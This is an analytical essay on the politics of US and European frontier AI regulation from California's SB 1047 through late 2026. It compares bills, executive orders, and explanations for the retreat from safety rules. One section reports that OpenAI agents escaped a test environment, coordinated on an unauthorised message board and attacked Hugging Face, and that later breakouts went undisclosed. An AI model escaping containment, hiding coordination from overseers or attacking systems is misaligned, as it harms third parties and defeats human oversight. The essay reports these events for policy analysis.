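The business groups had used the same federal work to argue against the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce insisted that Washington "IS acting" and cited draft guidance that the institute had produced under Biden's order. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal efforts. The federal measures therefore helped opponents argue against a state law, even though a president could revoke those measures alone and had no such power over the state law.

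Anthropic agreed that national security risks might in theory be a federal matter, but worried that Congress would not act before AI systems could be seriously misused, perhaps within one to three years.

### The bill Newsom signed

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state write better rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). One of their leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. In their final report, published in June 2025, they recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect incident reports, and that the law protect whistleblowers. SB 53 had been a short bill about whistleblowers and public computing until Wiener rewrote it based on those recommendations. Newsom signed it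 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Prohibition on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No |
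| Duty to be able to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of computing costs, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |

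The bill's design was the most visible change, but three other things had also changed by the time Newsom signed SB 53. He had a report from experts he had chosen. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI and Meta, which had opposed the earlier one, reacted mildly to the signing. And it had become hard to argue that Washington was handling the problem, because Trump had revoked Biden's order and Congress had passed no frontier law.

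The evidence of danger had also grown somewhat, and Anthropic had tightened its safeguards against biological weapons.

Newsom was still governor and a likely candidate for president, most leading American AI companies were still in his state, and trade groups still objected. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test, so it focuses on large developers at least as much as the bill he had rejected for that focus. His experts had accepted computing power as a useful criterion when combined with others, which may have changed his mind. If not, his first stated objection mattered less to the veto than his message suggests.

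### Money or overreach?

The case that money killed SB 1047 rests mainly on access to Newsom. An opinion piece, Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, notes that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and confidant of the governor, and that Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor with stakes in several AI companies, reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. It concludes that Newsom could not risk offending such people because he had presidential ambitions. The spending records add little evidence. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state government in the first half of 2024, but the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that this covered dozens of other policies too.

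SB 53's enactment shows that AI money could not block every frontier rule in California. The companies had at least as much to spend in 2025 as in 2024, and Andreessen Horowitz and its allies had launched Leading the Future the month before Newsom signed the bill. The legislature had also passed SB 1047 despite the lobbying against it. The evidence is still consistent with a weaker version of the money explanation, in which companies can stop the rules that would cost them most and tolerate disclosure rules.

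The overreach explanation, that SB 1047 failed because its requirements went too far, leads to a similar prediction. Anthropic, which leaned towards supporting the bill, thought it drew so much opposition partly because its backers "underrated" the need to avoid unnecessary burdens until very late. SB 53 left out several provisions that had worried Anthropic, including the audits, the identity checks and the short deadline for most incident reports. It kept public reporting, whistleblower protection and CalCompute, all of which Lofgren and Eshoo had praised in 2024.

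A critic of the companies could read the same changes as a list of what the industry wanted. The treatment of liability helps a little to decide between the two accounts. Anthropic counted SB 1047's liability rules among the bill's main benefits, because a company that might have to pay for a catastrophe has a reason to write a good safety plan. It warned that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk only public disapproval. SB 53 fines companies that don't follow their own published plans, but a company can still write a weak plan and follow it. Wiener gave up liability rules that even a sympathetic developer considered useful, and the strength of the opposition explains that more easily than poor drafting does. But Newsom's experts had also concentrated on transparency, and they may have thought it the better place to start.

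The comparison can't show how much each change mattered, because all the changes happened between the same two bills. Drafts of SB 53 with comments on liability from Newsom's staff would be more helpful.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, written by Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. That version would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed the bill that December after the legislature agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53. The agreed version drops the prohibition and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which Anthropic had thought too short in SB 1047.

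Trump's order threatening lawsuits against state AI laws did not stop New York Governor Kathy Hochul from signing the RAISE Act little more than a week later. Illinois followed with its own frontier AI bill, SB 315, in July 2026.

These states make it hard to argue that American politicians in general had lost interest in frontier safety. If failed forecasts or effective altruism's reputation had discredited the subject everywhere, state legislators should have dropped it too. Federal withdrawal may have encouraged them by removing the argument that state laws would duplicate federal ones. But all three states had Democratic governors, and frontier safety is a small part of what states do about AI. Migineishvili and colleagues cite a count of more than 131 state AI laws by 2024, most on other subjects, and found that official state reports on AI emphasised its benefits more than its risks.

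Not every Democratic governor wanted states to legislate. Jared Polis of Colorado signed one of the major state AI laws in 2024, but by the following summer he supported a federal moratorium, as Kraus notes.

The three states are also not independent tests. Hochul used California's law as a model, and Wiener had written that law after his first bill failed. The states' agreement on disclosure could mean that legislators everywhere will accept it, or only that one state found a workable compromise and others copied it. In both California and New York, though, a Democratic governor refused the stricter bill and signed a milder one. Neither governor needed pressure from Trump to do that, and his opposition to state laws did not stop either from signing.

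### Europe before and after Trump's victory

Kraus argues that Trump "cannot singlehandedly explain" why democracies turned away from AI safety, and France is his best example. In November 2023, a year before Trump won the 2024 election, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. They proposed voluntary self-regulation instead, so that European companies could compete. All three had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration earlier that month.

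France had changed its position. About 18 months earlier, it had proposed extending the act to general-purpose models. Since then, ChatGPT had been released and the French startup Mistral had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French digital minister, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". The desire to protect a national company and the fear of falling behind were enough to turn the French government against binding rules, without Trump's influence.

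Despite the three governments' objections, European negotiators agreed in December 2023 on an act that included duties for general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most powerful. The French case shows that commercial interests can change a government's position, but also that a legislature can still pass binding rules afterwards, which the US Congress did not do under similar pressure.

Britain is a weaker test of the election explanation. It renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, within a month of Trump's inauguration and days after Vance's speech in Paris. British ministers may have wanted to please the new administration, and Kraus thinks foreign leaders anxious to avoid disputes with Trump would hesitate to push policies he disliked. The timing fits but doesn't prove that Trump was the reason. Britain had also changed government in July 2024,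 when Labour replaced the Conservatives, who had founded the institute. In December Leicht still considered Britain an exception to the retreat, because Labour seemed to be keeping most of the Conservatives' safety commitments.

The British government had started to put more weight on growth before the American election. Labour commissioned its AI Opportunities Action Plan in the month it took office and published it a week before Trump's inauguration.

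## What happened when dangerous capabilities and incidents arrived in 2026

The United States in 2026 is easier to interpret than Britain. Trump remained president, Republicans held both chambers of Congress all year, and the rivalry with China continued. Meanwhile, AI companies announced much more dangerous models, and some of their models broke into other companies' systems.

Each explanation for the retreat implies something about how Washington should have reacted.

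| Explanation | Prediction for 2026 |
|---|---|
| The election and the tech right | The White House keeps refusing to impose duties on developers while the same allies have Trump's ear |
| Lobbying money | Policy follows the companies' wishes, and tightens if they ask for rules |
| Fear of China | No new checks while the race continues, whatever the evidence |
| Effective altruism's reputation | Officials dismiss warnings from people and companies linked to the movement |
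| Advocates' mistakes | Interest returns where advocates have changed their requests or their messengers |
| Missing harms | People who had asked for evidence reconsider, mainly about the dangers that appeared |
| Shallow momentum | New attention again produces measures that are easy to undo, unless voters care more |

These predictions were written in December 2026, when the results were already known. To limit hindsight bias, each relies only on its explanation's account of the earlier years.

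### Sacks leaves and Mythos arrives

In February 2026 the administration was still fighting disclosure rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, had proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as California does. The White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). On 20 March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

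David Sacks left his White House post later that month. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that he stepped down, while Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted in The Week's *AI*, says he was "pushed out".

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding previously unknown software flaws. An attacker who finds such a flaw first can exploit it before defenders know to repair it. Anthropic says the model has found thousands of flaws, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it can also work out how to exploit them, which makes attacks much faster to prepare. Anthropic shared Mythos only with the government and a small group of technology and financial companies.

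Most of these claims came from the model's developer. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon came close to matching the model in tests by OpenAI and by Britain's AI Security Institute.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a meeting of Wall Street leaders to hear how exposed they were. The Straits Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the discussions, reports that Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wanted stronger protections, while Michael Kratsios and Sacks argued that regulation would stifle innovation. Vice President Vance and others suggested making companies disclose information under the Defense Production Act, the law Biden had used for his reporting requirement.

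Vance may have been thinking of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as well as Mythos. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had just threatened to use the same law against the company, which wanted extra safeguards on the Pentagon's use of its models.

### How Trump's order shrank in May

Early drafts of a new executive order would have required companies to share their models with the government before releasing them, according to The Straits Times. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a system like the one for approving new drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, saying that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

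By 21 May, when Trump was due to sign, officials had made the testing voluntary. Companies could give national security agencies up to 90 days to examine a model before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support.

Trump called off the ceremony while executives were travelling to it. Kahn reports from press accounts that Sacks had phoned Trump that day, and that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had made similar calls. Sacks had attended briefings on the order earlier that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. He then told Trump that voluntary testing would turn into licensing in practice, and that a later president could easily make the testing compulsory. Trump told reporters he disliked "certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to hinder America's lead over China.

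These calls are the closest thing to direct proof in the history of the retreat that particular people changed the policy. The callers are known, and Trump changed course the same day. He may have had doubts already, and nobody has published a record of the conversations. But he did not yield as readily to another part of his coalition, the more than 60 loyalists, including Steve Bannon, who had urged him that week to test and approve powerful models before release. The day after the postponement, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing.

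Twelve days later Trump signed a smaller version, Executive Order 14409, which Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, compares with the one he had postponed. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
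2. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Companies can decline to take part. Unlike Biden's order, this one has no compute threshold, so a small model with dangerous skills could qualify. It also offers the government access to the model itself, which Biden's reporting duty did not. But the tests cover only cyber capabilities, leaving out biological weapons and evasion of human control.

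Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) stressed that Trump had not required safety tests. But the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) said the order's voluntary framework could become a foundation for "more substantial federal oversight", as Sacks had feared.

### Export controls instead of a licence

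Trump's June order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but it did not remove any power the government already had under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) points out that there was no AI safety law to use. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions in early July.

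In late June the administration also pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners that officials had approved. The Straits Times reported that both companies began treating Trump's voluntary order as mandatory.

Adam Thierer offered another explanation for the restrictions on Anthropic. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he said the administration's priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic". The Pentagon dispute makes that plausible, but Thierer's explanation doesn't account for why officials also restricted OpenAI, whose president had given $25 million to Trump's super PAC.

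Some of the industry now wanted predictable rules. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, saw a "real need for a formal process", according to a Politico article quoted in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026), summarising the same article, says executives complained that Trump's approach was worse than Biden's, whereas PYMNTS attributes that complaint only to Saif Khan, the former Biden adviser. It is therefore unclear how many executives would have preferred Biden's rules, but the complaints about unpredictability came from the industry itself.

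Khan blamed the confusion on the retreat. He said officials had dismissed the risks, so they had done "no preparatory work" and had not hired the experts needed to judge a model. The government had kept CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, but its staff did not necessarily have access to classified information or the cyber expertise of parts of the national security agencies.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

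In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and coordinated it on an unauthorised message board.

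No one had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the incident was much closer to the loss of control that Stuart Russell had described to senators in 2023 than to a criminal misusing a chatbot. It was far from a catastrophe, but it gave a specific example of danger to legislators who had asked for one.

CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI and other companies later disclosed more cases of agents breaking out, often weeks or months after they happened. The public learned of some breakouts only after independent researchers had found them. The retreat made a difference here because Trump had revoked the only federal requirement that frontier developers report their safety test results, and no incident-reporting law had replaced it.

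### The companies ask for regulation

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted the industry to slow down, preferably through regulation covering "all US frontier AI companies", because some would not cooperate voluntarily. Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported a slowdown. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Musk apparently did too. Musk had helped to stop a voluntary testing scheme less than four months earlier.

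Trump called the companies' fears "a hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever wanted regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. Sacks, by contrast, suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would protect Anthropic from newer rivals. He also said companies could slow down without permission and had good reason to, since victims of a serious cyberattack might sue them.

Trump and Sacks both rejected the rules, though they disagreed about whether the rules would hurt or help the companies. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the White House and its allies as increasingly alone in wanting development to speed up without government rules. Bessent was still helping to plan an independent regulator, modelled on the body through which American stockbrokers police themselves under government supervision, but the plan had not got beyond a draft.

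Trump was more flexible with China. On 25 September, after his summit with Xi Jinping, the administration announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Four days later, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI (The Standard, *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar, to head task force*). The two positions are compatible if the dialogue is meant only to stop an incident from becoming a crisis.

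### The White House Accord and the task forces

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities, set up internal teams to do so, work with independent auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the agreement morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Nvidia signed even though its chief executive had dismissed AI risks as overblown, which suggests the promises were not very demanding.

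The accord closely resembles the commitments Biden secured in July 2023, which also relied on the companies to keep their word. The plans for auditors and a committee go further. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report on a later meeting with the companies, they are to have internal teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026, and the committee is to meet by 31 January 2027.

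The same day, Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. The force's main purpose, quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World". Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

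The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its charter also requires it to review how companies and agencies report incidents, and to recommend improvements that need no new legal powers. It told AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 12 November, the members discussed national standards for reporting safety incidents, and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and others to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences.

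The Justice Department created a task force of its own, mostly to prosecute misuse. The task force will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). By early December the federal government was paying far more attention to frontier risk than in January, but it still imposed no general safety duty on developers.

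### Congress and the midterms

Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu both supported binding rules by late 2026, though their doubts in 2024 are the best early evidence of the retreat in Congress. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, written with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require developers to report incidents, assess their models' safety and submit to independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

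This emergency power goes well beyond disclosure, though it is not the licensing that Obernolte rejected in 2024. Lieu plans to push for an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after some catastrophic incidents.

Obernolte and Trahan had published a draft on 4 June, after Anthropic announced Mythos but before the Hugging Face attack. So the attack can't explain why they began, though it may have helped them find supporters. Obernolte also wanted to override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have done so for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI.

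Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. AI mattered to many voters, but Wiblin, who favours stronger safety rules, ranks it only fourth or fifth among the causes of the result (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Two weeks after the election, Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that it would not override stricter state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and Trahan may go ahead without him.

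The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI bills and wants similar federal rules. Two Democrats and a Republican have started an AI safety caucus in the House, with more than two dozen members. But Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because they want to protect their own authority. And Chuck Schumer, whose 2023 forums produced no frontier AI law, will still lead the Senate Democrats.

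Trump can also veto anything Congress passes. If every Democrat supported a frontier bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. To override a veto, it would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans. Wiblin therefore expects more from narrower measures, such as whistleblower protections, or from provisions attached to bills that Congress has to pass.

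### How the predictions did

| Explanation | What happened by early December | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The election and the tech right | Sacks and his allies delayed the May order, and Trump left testing voluntary, but his administration also blocked models | Mostly right |
| Lobbying money | Companies got self-policing, but not the order or regulation that some of them supported | Mixed |
| Fear of China | Officials considered compulsory sharing of models despite the rivalry | Wrong about whether checks could return |
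| Effective altruism's reputation | Senior officials took Anthropic's warning seriously | Mostly wrong |
| Advocates' mistakes | Officials worried about cyberattacks did more than advocates to reopen the debate | Hardly tested |
| Missing harms | Legislators and officials reconsidered, but Trump did not accept binding rules | Right about the debate, wrong about the outcome |
| Shallow momentum | The White House again relied on an executive order and voluntary promises | Right so far |

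The content of the June order further supports the missing-harms explanation. The order's tests measured only the cybersecurity danger that Mythos had shown. If general alarm about AI had driven the policy, we would expect the tests to cover biological weapons too, especially since Trump's own Action Plan had warned about them. Similarly, officials turned to incident reporting after agents broke out at OpenAI and other companies.

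Access mattered more than money in the one decision where we can compare them. Greg Brockman and his wife had given Trump's super PAC five times as much as Musk had, counting the gifts The Lever listed. Brockman's company, OpenAI, supported the May order, but Trump listened to Musk and Sacks. Money may still have had some influence, because Musk had also spent heavily on Trump's behalf in 2024, and donors often get access that others don't. But Trump's refusal to accept regulation in September shows that he was not simply doing what the leading AI companies wanted.

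Trump's use of China as a reason to postpone the May order also looks weaker given the chip sales his government was allowing. Ten days before the postponement, the Commerce Department had already approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, but it is still odd to postpone a voluntary test to protect America's lead while letting China buy the chips it needs to catch up.

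### What else changed

Sacks's departure is the biggest problem for this test. He left shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the White House might have become more open to safety policy because the main opponent of such policy had gone. Nguyen lists his exit as one reason for the change, along with Mythos and new AI rules in other countries, but the dates don't show how much each contributed.

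But Sacks kept his influence. He helped to stop the May order from outside the government, and in October he was still advising Trump, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026). His absence from daily meetings may have let a draft get further than it otherwise would have, but it can't explain why Obernolte and Lieu moved towards binding rules in Congress, or why Bessent called in the bankers after Anthropic's warning. White House drafts or emails from March would help show whether his exit mattered, because a plan for compulsory testing that predated Mythos would suggest that it did.

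The effect of the companies' change of position on policy is easier to separate from the effect of the evidence of danger. Policy changed most between April and June, before the heads of several leading AI companies supported a slowdown in September, and the early drafts went further than the voluntary scheme that OpenAI and Anthropic supported. This suggests that officials were not responding mainly to what companies asked for. The companies could still have influenced officials indirectly, since Anthropic's account of Mythos started the debate.

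The midterms could also have mattered. Trump signed the accord five weeks before them, when public opinion was turning against AI and data centres, and a signing ceremony with company leaders was an easy way to look responsible. That would explain the accord's timing and weakness, but it is a poor explanation for the April and May arguments over compulsory testing, most of which took place in private.

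Republicans will lose control of Congress in January 2027. If Congress then passes a binding frontier AI bill and Trump vetoes it, there will be much stronger evidence that he and his allies are the main obstacle. If Democrats control both chambers and such a bill never reaches a vote, it will be harder to blame Trump.
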